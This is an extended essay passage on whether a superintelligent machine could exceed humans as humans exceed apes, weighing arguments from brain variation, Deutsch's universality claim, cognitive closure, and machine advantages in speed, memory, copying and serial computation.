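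A Slate Star Codex post considers whether Einstein might really be as far above an average person as that person is above a mouse. Brain size gives this idea little support. In one sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 millilitres, a difference of 450. The largest chimpanzee brain in the post's figures is 500 millilitres, so the smallest brain in the sample is at least 550 millilitres larger than a chimpanzee's, though the post calls the two differences about the same. The largest brain in the sample is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, while the smallest is at least 2.1 times the size of a chimpanzee's.

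Adjusting brain size for body size does not settle how large the gap between chimpanzees and humans is. On one common index, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The chimpanzee score is five times the mouse score, while the human score is only three times the chimpanzee score, so the gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio. But the gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger as a difference, at 5 points against 2. Any claim about the size of a gap has the weakness that it depends on a choice of scale, including the claim that Einstein is close to the average person.

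The post also points out that a wide human range would not count against the possibility of superintelligence. If evolution produced that range from an ape in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. The post gives the example of body size in whales, which descended from land animals no larger than a horse and became the largest animals on Earth once conditions favoured size.

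Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks similarity between brains doesn't imply that improvement is easy, however wide the range of human ability is. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some go at hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. The slow ones have the same design as the fast ones but have broken fuel tanks, and an afternoon's repair would make them fast. A home-built car that can match the slowest rocket car may still need another two centuries of engineering to match the fastest, so its builder would be wrong to infer from the rocket cars' similarity that only small changes remain. The best humans may likewise be better instances of the same design rather than examples of a better one. A dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, but nobody thinks that a machine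 that can match a dead brain will soon surpass a living one.

One reason to expect such faults is that harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them gradually. Suppose a gene that helps build the brain breaks in one of every 100,000 copies per generation, and carrying a broken copy reduces a person's number of children by 1 per cent. Broken copies then become more common until about one copy in 1,000 is broken, at which point selection removes them as fast as they appear. With thousands of such genes, people would differ in how many faults they carry and therefore in how well they think. This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be to improve a brain with no faults.

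Grace allows that other sources of variation would support a stronger conclusion. If some gifted people owe their ability to a new and better arrangement of neurons rather than to having unusually few faults, they would be evidence that improvements to the design are within reach. Slate Star Codex objects that harmful mutations explain why people differ, but not why the differences are so large compared with the gap between humans and other animals. Until researchers know what made von Neumann's brain different, his achievements are evidence of how much a human brain can do when it works well, but not of how easy it would be to build a better one.

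## Whether humans can already understand anything understandable

Premise 4 of the hardware-gap argument is that the human level is not a ceiling. Some people accept that machines could think faster and remember more than humans, but deny that any mind could have ideas permanently beyond human reach. They claim that human minds have universality, the ability, given time and tools, to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, and there are no further thresholds.

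In his novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), Greg Egan imagines a "General Intelligence Theorem". As Yudkowsky describes it, under this theorem a mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so Egan's future has no superintelligences, even though many human-level minds run on fast computers. Yudkowsky thinks the obvious inspiration for the theorem is a real idea from the theory of computation.

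### Universal computers

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which rules it applies next. With different tables, the machine might add numbers or sort them. Turing proved that a single machine, called a universal machine, can do all of these jobs. Someone writes another machine's table on its tape, and the universal machine looks up each rule and carries it out. A phone can likewise run a calculator, a map or a chess program without any new parts.

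According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following definite rules. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) suggests that some experts treat the human level as special because of this equivalence, but notes that it assumes a person with unlimited time and paper. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, defends a stronger, physical version. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he writes that a computer can in principle emulate, in as much detail as anyone likes, everything that the laws of physics require objects to do, which includes whatever brains do.

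Universality in this sense is easy to achieve. Yudkowsky mentions Conway's Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Those few rules are enough to build a universal computer.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, rejects the fear that humans might be to future machines as insects are to humans. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any universal computer can emulate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything that a machine can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and technology can equalise both. Hassabis similarly holds that a general system could learn anything computable, given enough time and memory.

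Deutsch uses "thinking" to mean creating explanations. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that every thinking being must do it in fundamentally the same way.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch* (2022), Deutsch divides the argument into a hardware part and a software part, where software means the algorithm. The hardware part is that a brain can run any program given enough time and memory. The software part is whether some concepts are inherently beyond human comprehension. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks they may be. He reasons that humans can comprehend quantum mechanics and apes cannot, so extraterrestrials with suitably adapted brains might comprehend something that humans cannot. Deutsch replies that a specialised part of a brain is still a computer, which exchanges electrical and chemical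 signals with the parts around it. He argues that an artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job, so people could add whatever part they lacked.

Deutsch applies this reasoning to chimpanzees too. He told Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016) that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge of how to learn language, but that only surgery on a tiny scale could put it there. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that human and chimpanzee brains differ mostly in their algorithms. They disagree about whether another algorithm could improve on the human one as much as the human one improves on the chimpanzee's.

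Many people never understand quantum computing, however well someone explains it, which is an obvious difficulty for the claim that humans can understand anything understandable. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch blamed culture and motivation, except in cases of brain damage, and compared these adults to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel pointed out that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQs. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified trait, perhaps in their appearance, might lead both sets of parents to treat them alike. That is possible, but the only reason to believe in such a trait is to preserve Deutsch's theory.

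History gives Deutsch better support. People with modern brains invented almost nothing for most of their existence, so failing to understand something does not prove that people can't. Deutsch thinks early cultures trained children so thoroughly to conform that hardly anyone tried anything new. But if culture can explain any failure, however widespread, no failure can count against his theory. Deutsch accepts that no experiment could prove it wrong. He argues that anyone who says something is impossible to understand should explain why, as mathematicians have done for problems that no computer can solve.

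Harris found it suspicious that humans should have "just barely crossed the finish line into infinity". However, the first species to cross such a line would soon start doing science, long before evolution could carry it much further, so the first people to discuss the line would expect to be only just past it. This answers Harris's objection, but it is not evidence that the line exists.

### Running a program without understanding it

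Yudkowsky's main objection is that someone who can carry out any computation can't necessarily understand everything that is understandable. Some people probably cannot learn linear algebra. Suppose one of them were immortal, never got bored, and had endless paper. By following simple rules, this person could simulate by hand a giant Turing machine that simulates John von Neumann. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person simulating him would not, because the representations needed to understand it would be on the paper and not in the person's brain.

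The work would also be very slow. If simulating one second of von Neumann's thought took 10^14 steps, and the person did one step a second, they would need about three million years to simulate that second and more than eleven billion years to simulate an hour.

Yudkowsky notes that his example resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined someone who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The standard reply is that the whole system of person, rules and paper may understand Chinese even though the person does not. Yudkowsky's example is consistent with that reply, because his argument requires only that the person does not understand.

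A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* similarly argues that at kindergarten age he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, from which programmers can build any computation. But he would not have known why he was doing it, and could not have worked out the rules again if he had forgotten them.

The inference from computation to understanding also applies too widely. According to Yudkowsky, an immortal mouse would count as a universal computer, as would most complex systems. If that were enough for universal understanding, mice would have it too, and the argument would no longer distinguish humans from chimpanzees.

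Deutsch could reply that nobody needs to simulate von Neumann by hand, because a brain could run the right program directly. But by his own account, a surgeon could also give a chimpanzee the right program, so universal hardware does not distinguish humans from chimpanzees. His argument depends on the claim that humans already have a program for explaining things and that no other program is better in kind.

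Popper's account of knowledge does not establish that claim. Two minds may both learn by guessing and criticising, yet one may be far better at guessing. Deutsch himself describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively. Suppose a correct theory has twenty parts, each part has ten possible versions, and a mind can test only complete theories, at one per second. Testing them all would take about three trillion years. A mind that could see at once which two versions of each part were worth considering would have about a million theories left, and could test them in twelve days. Both minds use the same method and neither is incapable of reaching the theory, but the first would almost certainly never find it because its search would take too long.

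### In principle, in a lifetime and in one mind

Saying that humans can solve or understand something may mean that they could do so with unlimited time and memory, that they could do so within a lifetime, or that one person could grasp the whole result. The claim that humans can understand anything understandable is most plausible if it allows them unlimited time and memory. But humans and chimpanzees both have limited time and memory, and the difference between them is what they can do in the time they have.

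Deutsch's own example of a limit on speed is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. With 30 cities there are about 4 × 10^30 possible round trips. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would eventually find the shortest, but it would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe. An algorithm known since 1962 needs only about n² × 2^n steps for n cities. At a billion steps per second, it would solve the problem for 30 cities in about a quarter of an hour.

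Faster hardware can also make new tasks possible. Yampolskiy's example is Intel's 286 processor, which is too slow to recognise speech as someone talks, though a faster version could. He suggests that a dog might learn to play decent chess after thousands of years of training, but admits that this is speculation.

Whether one person can grasp a whole idea depends partly on working memory, which holds only a few items at once. Deutsch counts writing as an extension of memory, and writing does extend storage. But someone who looks at a portrait through a pinhole could write down the colour of every spot and still not recognise the face. People get round this limit by compressing what they know. A student learns the definition of a vector space line by line, and a mathematician then treats the whole definition as one item. Nobody has shown that every true theory can be compressed in this way,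 but if every one can, a small working memory slows people down without putting any true theory beyond their understanding.

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge, and concludes that it can fail even when both sides communicate perfectly and want it to succeed. In this model, explainers who know more may find it harder to explain their insights. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to doubt that a machine could make an idea understandable to humans just by being clever enough.

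### Truths that may be closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view to Deutsch. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. A monkey may grasp things that a rat cannot, but presumably no monkey can grasp what an electron is, even though electrons are real. McGinn asks why humans should be the exception, and invites anyone who thinks people today could know everything to consider the same claim about Cro-Magnons.

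A mind may notice that something needs explaining even if it cannot grasp the explanation. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never arrive at the concept of an atom, so it would always be puzzled by physical events that atoms explain. He thinks humans are in this position about consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain must produce conscious experience, but introspection reveals only the experience, not how it depends on the brain. He adds that anyone who understood a full theory of how a bat's brain produces its experience of echolocation would know what that experience is like, which he thinks humans cannot know.

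Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses having a true theory with finding it intuitive. Perhaps nobody can picture a particle in two places at once, but physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe such particles accurately. People might likewise find the true theory of consciousness without ever feeling that it makes sense. Vlerick and Boudry argue only that McGinn has not shown that any true theory is beyond human reach, and they leave open that some may be.

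Their distinction makes universality more plausible but less important. If physicists can have a true theory without an intuitive grasp of it, a better mind could have both. Such a mind might see at a glance what physicists have to derive line by line, much as people see where a thrown ball will land.

The same issue arises for researchers trying to explain what happens inside neural networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "alien concepts" to mean concepts that affect a machine's behaviour but that nobody could translate into human terms. It proposes a principle, modelled on Deutsch's view and the Church-Turing thesis, that people can understand everything important about the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. A weaker version covers only most of what is important.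 The paper offers no argument for either version and doesn't define the class of systems. Turing could prove that universal machines exist because he had defined a machine exactly, but nobody has yet defined an explanation precisely enough for a similar proof.

Some evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the program's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to chess ideas. They kept only ideas containing something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Four of the world's best grandmasters tried to solve positions based on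 these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. All four did better when they tried again.

The very best players, at least, can therefore learn some superhuman knowledge of chess. But Schut and colleagues first discarded any idea that they could not teach to another AI program. This was a sensible way to find useful lessons, but it may have removed the ideas hardest for people to learn, so the experiment cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge human players are unable to learn.

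### Whether greater minds would be incomprehensible

Even if humans can't understand some truths, a superintelligence need not be as baffling to people as people are to chimpanzees. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who made this point in reply to a claim that future machines would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly, and they already have sciences of mind, such as computer science and neuroscience, that apply to minds much more capable than their own.

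The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that humans can reason about even a computer built around a star, in a way that no chimpanzee can reason about human politics. Physics limits how much computing such a machine could do. If there were many of them, the speed of light would delay messages between them. Game theory and evolutionary theory suggest that different patterns of information inside each one would compete for its finite resources.

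Hanson and Naam show that humans could understand a greater mind in general terms, which chimpanzees cannot do with human minds. This does not mean that humans could understand its particular thoughts. A beginner who knows the rules of chess can confidently predict that the world champion will win, but not which moves the champion will play or why they are good. Similarly, Naam calculates a limit on how much the star-sized computer could think, but not what it would think about.

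Yudkowsky concedes that human powers of abstraction seem sufficient to understand every future technology people can now imagine. He calls this weak evidence that greater powers would not help. One reason for caution is that people can only list technologies they can imagine. If there is a true threshold of generality, he thinks a mind reaches it when it can quickly form suitable representations for almost any solvable problem. Humans, who may need years to learn the concepts of a single science, would still be below it.

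### What universality would rule out

If universality is true, no mind could have an idea that humans could not reach with enough time and the right tools. So no mind could surpass humans in the way that humans surpass chimpanzees, who could never produce linear algebra.

Even if human minds are universal, reaching a superintelligence's ideas could take them an enormous number of people and years, and a mind could still greatly exceed the best humans through speed, memory and reliability. Deutsch's remedy is to give people the same technology. But a person whose added hardware matched the machine's would also be far more capable than anyone alive today, so his argument assumes that such minds are possible.

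A mind that worked a thousand times faster than a scientist could do forty years of research in about two weeks. One that remembered every medical paper could connect two findings that no doctor had read together. Greater reliability would matter most in long chains of reasoning. Someone who makes one mistake in a thousand steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a 10,000-step argument without error, while a mind that makes one in a million would succeed 99 per cent of the time. People can catch many of their mistakes by checking, but checking takes time and they can make mistakes in that too.

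## Whether machines could think faster and more flexibly

Neurons are slow compared with the parts of a computer. A fast-firing neuron sends about a hundred spikes, or brief electrical pulses, per second. A transistor, the basic switch in a computer chip, can turn on and off billions of times per second. Signals also travel faster between the parts of a machine. At 75 metres per second, a nerve signal takes about two thousandths of a second to cross the 15 centimetres of a human brain. Light in a glass fibre covers 400 kilometres in that time. A machine that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person could therefore be 40 metres across without its signal delays being longer, relative to its speed of thought, than those in a brain.

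### A subjective year in 53 minutes

Yudkowsky and Soares use the difference in switching speed to estimate how fast a machine could think. The estimate appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor that switches a billion times per second is ten million times as fast as a neuron that spikes a hundred times per second. But one switch does much less than one spike, so they allow 1,000 sequential switches for each spike, which reduces the speed advantage to a factor of 10,000. At that rate, a machine doing human-style thinking would get through a year of thought in about 53 minutes.

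The figure of 1,000 is deliberately generous to the brain. In the simplest model, each neuron is either firing or not, and fixed circuits determine which neurons fire next. A machine built this way would run at the full speed of its transistors, but it probably wouldn't do the work of a brain, because spikes vary in strength and timing and fixed circuits cannot learn. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore imagine that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron, and that these transistors must change 1,000 times in a row for every spike, as if 999 separate interactions altered the pulse along its route. This doesn't include the steps needed to determine whether the neuron fires. They would be surprised if that took many more than a thousand further steps. If it took exactly a thousand, the factor would fall to 5,000.

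Even if the estimate is wrong by a large factor, machines keep an advantage:

| Switches in a row for each spike | Speed compared with a human | Time for a year of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 times | 53 minutes |
| 100,000 | 100 times | 3.7 days |
| 1 million | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| 10 million | the same | 1 year |

The calculation assumes that someone knows how to arrange the transistors to do the same thinking as a brain, and that enough of them are working at once. A machine that can do only as much computing per second as one brain will run the brain's algorithm no faster than the brain does, however fast each transistor is.

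Because of these assumptions, the estimate does not predict the speed of any actual system. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as a lower bound on what is physically possible, since transistors this fast already exist and better switches could only raise the figure. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021) proposes judging human intelligence on a scale from zero to what physics allows, instead of comparing it with other animals. The estimate concerns where humans fall on that scale for speed. Existing systems are much slower than the bound. Language models typically write tens to hundreds of words per second, and one that writes a hundred is about 40 times as fast as a person speaking. Yudkowsky allows that an early advanced AI might think more slowly than a human overall if running it at all took a large share of the world's computers.

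### How much computing a brain does

A machine needs 10,000 times the brain's computing power to run the brain's algorithm 10,000 times as fast. Yudkowsky crudely estimates the brain's computing power at 10^16 operations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 100 spikes per second. But most neurons in the cortex average only a few spikes per second. At three spikes per second, the estimate falls to 3 × 10^14 operations per second.

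Other methods give estimates above and below these. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites Ralph Merkle's 1989 figure of 10^12 to 10^15 logical operations per second. *Artificial Stupidity* gives 10^14 instructions per second, based on comparing the brain with the computing a robot needs to find edges in an image. It also gives Bostrom's upper figure of about 10^17. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives 10^15 to 10^16 and says that different methods consistently point to that range, including counting neurons, scaling up from simulations of small pieces of brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles hearing.

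The highest of these figures is 100,000 times the lowest. They differ partly because "operation" can mean anything from flipping one logical switch to multiplying two long numbers. A single high-end AI chip now does about 10^15 multiplications and additions per second. The speed that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would take the raw power of 10,000 such chips if a brain does 10^15 operations per second, or a million if it does 10^17. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, so companies already build close to what is needed, at least if the chips could divide the work without losing time passing data between them.

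A brain's computing rate may also be far higher than any of these figures. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which a minority of participants suspected that single neurons are much more powerful than people generally believe. If so, the computers of the day fell short of a brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. The largest of them did roughly 10^11 operations per second. At that upper limit, a brain does about 10^21, and it would take a million of today's chips to match one person thinking at normal speed.

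### Ten bits per second

The rate at which people take in and act on information is easier to measure than the brain's total computing. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts this rate at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters per second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, and the typist handles about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters instead.

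The rate is about the same when people do not have to move. In blindfold contests, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which comes to 12 bits per second. Someone who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Other activities in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects. The light-sensitive cells that give one eye its colour vision can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so almost none of what reaches the senses affects what a person does.

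*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that this rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. It includes which key a typist presses, but not how hard. But the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought and not to the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that they believe this unconscious control engages most neurons in the nervous system. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including activities such as walking could give much higher rates.

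Zheng and Meister consider the related objection that people unconsciously learn a great deal from what they see. They reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted, but learning that lines fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180 takes only about two bits. This is a fair reply about learning the general statistics of a scene, but it doesn't answer Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's point about controlling a body from moment to moment.

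Machines can take in text much faster than people can. At about one bit per character, a book of 100,000 words contains around 500,000 bits, and a person reading at the fastest rate in the survey would need about three hours to finish it. Genewein and colleagues note that language models can take in several books within seconds. Someone who reads two books a week for 70 years gets through 7,280, according to *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers*. At one book per second, a machine would finish them in about two hours.

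The survey shows that people receive and report ideas through a very narrow channel, and that a machine's channel can be much wider. But throughput doesn't measure thinking. A mathematician who works for an hour on a yes-or-no question produces only one bit, while a phone playing a film processes millions of bits per second without thinking at all.

Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts at once, each at 10 bits per second, but that almost nothing is known about why they can't. If this limit is an accident of how animal brains evolved, machines wouldn't necessarily have it. If any mind has to work on one thing at a time to act coherently, a machine might have the same limit, though it could still finish each thing sooner.

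### Serial depth

Some work, such as counting the votes in an election, can be split among many people working at the same time. Other work consists of steps that each need the result of the one before. For example, a program that forecasts the weather minute by minute cannot calculate the conditions at noon until it has those at 11.59. Serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another in this way. Adding workers speeds up a vote count, but work with great serial depth can be finished sooner only if the steps themselves are faster.

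Brains can't carry out long sequences of steps quickly. In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron can fire only about a hundred times per second, so anything a person does within a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row. This limit has become known as the hundred-step rule. Someone who recognises a friend's face in half a second has used no more than about 50 steps. Billions of neurons may contribute to each step, but there is no time for a thousand steps in sequence.

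Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with an imaginary conversation. If people had exchanged one remark every five seconds for the past 150,000 years, the conversation would be about 10^12 remarks long. An ordinary processor from 2013 can carry out about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. By the hundred-step rule, a brain goes through about 2.5 × 10^11 sequential steps in 80 years, which the processor would match in about four minutes. This comparison overstates the processor's advantage, since each of its steps is as simple as one multiplication, while each of the brain's involves billions of neurons. But if a task needs more sequential steps than a brain can complete in the time available, adding more brains doesn't help.

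Since about 2004, processors have hardly become faster at running a single sequence of steps, and gains have come mainly from running more steps at once. A machine mind might therefore keep a very large but nearly fixed advantage over brains in serial speed, while its capacity for parallel work continued to grow.

### Whether speed makes a mind smarter

Chalmers treats gains in speed and gains in intelligence as logically independent, so there could be runaway growth in either without the other. Suppose engineers simulated on a computer always need two years of their own time to double its speed. The first doubling takes two years by an outside clock, the second takes one and the third takes six months. On paper, the speed would become infinite within four years, but the laws of physics would stop the process at some finite speed. The engineers would be faster by the end, but no cleverer.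 Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen when computers did the research on faster computers, but now expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware.

Vinge's example of a sped-up dog illustrates the same distinction. A dog thinking at 10,000 times normal speed would experience a thousand years in about five weeks, but the extra time would not enable it to form the ideas it lacks. Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster, and that dogs and worms differ in more than speed.

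An extra thousand years of thinking would be worth far more to a human than to a dog, because humans can write things down, build tools and correct old mistakes. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A prisoner who needed five years to find a way out would escape in under three minutes of the captors' time. Vinge still calls such a mind only weakly superhuman, and thinks it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed is more than 57,000 years of experience, and human minds did not evolve to last that long.

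Hutter considers a society of minds running on a computer that is made faster. If the people and their surroundings sped up equally, those inside would notice nothing except that the outside world had slowed down. People outside would see the society speed up until they could follow it only by recording it and playing it back slowly. If the society ran 10,000 times as fast as the outside world, a recording of one day would take 27 years to watch. Eventually the recording technology would fail too. Because efficiently compressed messages look like random noise to anyone who can't decode them, outsiders might not recognise what they saw as intelligent.

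Playing a recording slowly can also help distinguish an advantage in speed from one in quality. If a patient human could follow everything in it, the society would have only a speed advantage. Its members would have a quality advantage as well if the human studied the recording for years and still could not see why anyone did what they did. Hutter thinks outsiders could follow such a recording if there were an upper limit on intelligence and humans were already near it, which he considers unlikely.

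In practice the two kinds of advantage overlap. Hutter points out that speeding up a mind but not its surroundings gives it more time to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions by any deadline. A chess program that can look further ahead before its clock runs out plays better moves. But this works only if the algorithm makes good use of the extra time, and many algorithms level off after a while. A better algorithm can also make up for much lower speed. Yudkowsky notes that the world champion Garry Kasparov examined about two chess moves per second and still played about as well as Deep Blue, which examined at least a hundred million times as many.

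### Waiting for experiments

A fast thinker may have to spend most of its time waiting. Suppose a research project spends a share w of its time on experiments and the rest on thinking. If the thinking becomes k times as fast and the experiments do not, the whole project becomes

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

times as fast. With thinking at 10,000 times human speed, a project that spends half its time on experiments finishes only about twice as soon. One that spends a tenth of its time on them finishes about ten times as soon, and one that needs no experiments gets the full factor of 10,000.

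Yudkowsky gives particle physics and mathematics as the two extremes. Particle physicists depend on accelerators that take many years and a lot of money to build, and nobody can see how faster thinking alone would get them results much sooner. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Mathematicians need almost nothing except thought, and AI agents have since proved major results without having to wait for any apparatus. Most sciences fall in between. Genewein and colleagues point out that organisms, economies and societies change at their own pace. A study of whether a drug slows ageing over ten years takes ten years unless a simulation can replace the patients, and an accurate enough simulation may not exist.

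Yudkowsky replies that if instruments were the main limit, most laboratories wouldn't close at night and leave them idle. Astronomers and particle physicists don't leave theirs idle. This is good evidence that the speed of thinking often limits research now, but it doesn't show that it still would if thinking became much faster. A laboratory that uses its instruments for eight hours a day can get at most three times as much use from them by running around the clock, and after that the instruments become the limit.

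More money would then go into faster instruments. Nobody has had much reason to build robots that work faster than their operators can follow, but that would change if the operators thought thousands of times faster. Building new instruments takes time, though, which is itself the kind of delay the objection describes. Some laboratories deliver custom-made DNA or protein within 72 hours of an order, which would be a wait of up to 82 years for a mind running at 10,000 times human speed.

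Yudkowsky's last reply is that people make poor use of the data they already have. He suggests picturing a fast AI as a whole civilisation rather than one thinker shut in a box. This civilisation would examine every observation for its implications and plan each experiment to reveal as much as possible. His example in 2013 was predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. If thought alone could solve that problem, he expected molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) to follow very soon.

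Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict most protein shapes accurately, which supports the claim that computing can replace a great deal of laboratory work. But AlphaFold reduced the need for new experiments by learning from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed. Speed alone would save fewer experiments, since a fast mind with poor judgement would only reach the end of its data sooner. Better judgement would help more, because it would let a mind choose the few experiments worth waiting for.

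### Memory, hardware and design

Machines also have advantages unrelated to transistor speed. Genewein and colleagues trace most of them to the fact that an AI is software. Its developers have its complete description, so they can run it on any sufficiently powerful computer, pause it, copy it and change it. Genewein and colleagues argue that these advantages grow with computing power, so faster computers would widen the gap between machines and people, even though people would also benefit from using those computers.

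Better memory would make a single mind more capable. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, and they forget much of what they read. A machine's working memory can be vastly larger and faster, and today's language models have already memorised large parts of the internet. The advantage in long-term storage is less obvious. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) calculates an upper bound of roughly 60 terabytes for the brain by multiplying about 10^14 connections by about 5 bits each. A few large hard drives hold that much, but a machine, unlike a brain, can be given more storage. Storing a fact also doesn't guarantee using it at the right moment, and Genewein and colleagues list tasks involving very long texts among those that current models still do badly.

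Software can also move to better hardware, perhaps even while it is running. An AI's owners can transfer it to a larger computer, or spread its parts over several kinds of hardware, and it keeps everything it has learned. They do not have to start again with a new mind each time hardware improves, though the AI will think better only if its algorithm can use the extra power.

The most important advantage for quality may be that people can edit a machine's design. Evolution changed human brains only through small mutations, and every intermediate brain had to keep its owner alive. Engineers can try a drastic change on a copy, test it, and delete the copy if it fails. A machine mind might also edit itself. Yudkowsky calls the ability to rewrite one's own code, and so create new ways of representing any problem, an obvious threshold that humans have not crossed.

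Developers can edit any of the billions of numbers in a trained neural network, but today they rarely know which edits would make it think better, because they don't understand what most of the numbers do. They therefore usually improve their systems by changing the training procedure or the data and training again, which takes time and money. Retraining is still much faster than evolution, and a better understanding of networks could make direct editing more useful.

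Genewein and colleagues also list some disadvantages of digital minds. Brains compute with continuous physical quantities, such as the voltage across a cell membrane, and this could in principle use less energy than digital computing. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while one high-end AI chip can draw 700. Digital machines also have to convert between numbers and physical quantities whenever they sense or move anything. These disadvantages raise the cost of running a digital mind, but an owner who can pay for the electricity can still build a bigger machine.

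The third disadvantage could affect how well machines think. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, general ideas because they can communicate so little per second. Someone who can say only a few words about a battle has to work out what mattered in it, whereas a machine that can send the complete record does not, and so may never develop the habit of abstraction. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to reason with human abstractions, but say it is unclear whether the models could form new ones that are as good. Engineers could also limit how much a machine can communicate if that turned out to help, so the argument counts more against particular designs than against machines in general.

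### Copies and groups

Once an AI has learned a skill such as medicine, its owners can copy both its program and its memories exactly, so the copies don't have to learn the skill themselves. Identical twins share something like the program but not the memories. Owners can also keep backups, and start or stop thousands of copies as the amount of work changes.

Copies can also share what they learn after they are made. If a thousand copies of one system each spend an hour on different problems, their owners can average the resulting changes to the copies' networks and apply that average to all of them. Each copy then gains something from a thousand hours of experience. This works best among systems with the same design. Genewein and colleagues warn that even then, a record of someone else's actions can mislead a learner. A doctor may have chosen a drug because of something the record leaves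 out, such as how the patient looked, and a machine that learns from the record may prescribe it to the wrong people.

Shared learning can therefore make each mind better, but Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies of a system does not make any one copy more intelligent. Hutter writes that ant colonies seem cleverer than single ants, but that decisions show no clear tendency to improve as more individuals take part.

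Identical copies are weaker as a group because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,001 advisers each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is almost certain to be right. If they are copies that reason in exactly the same way, they all give the same answer, and the vote is right only 60 per cent of the time. Owners can give copies different instructions, information or training to make their errors differ. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much this helps groups built from one model.

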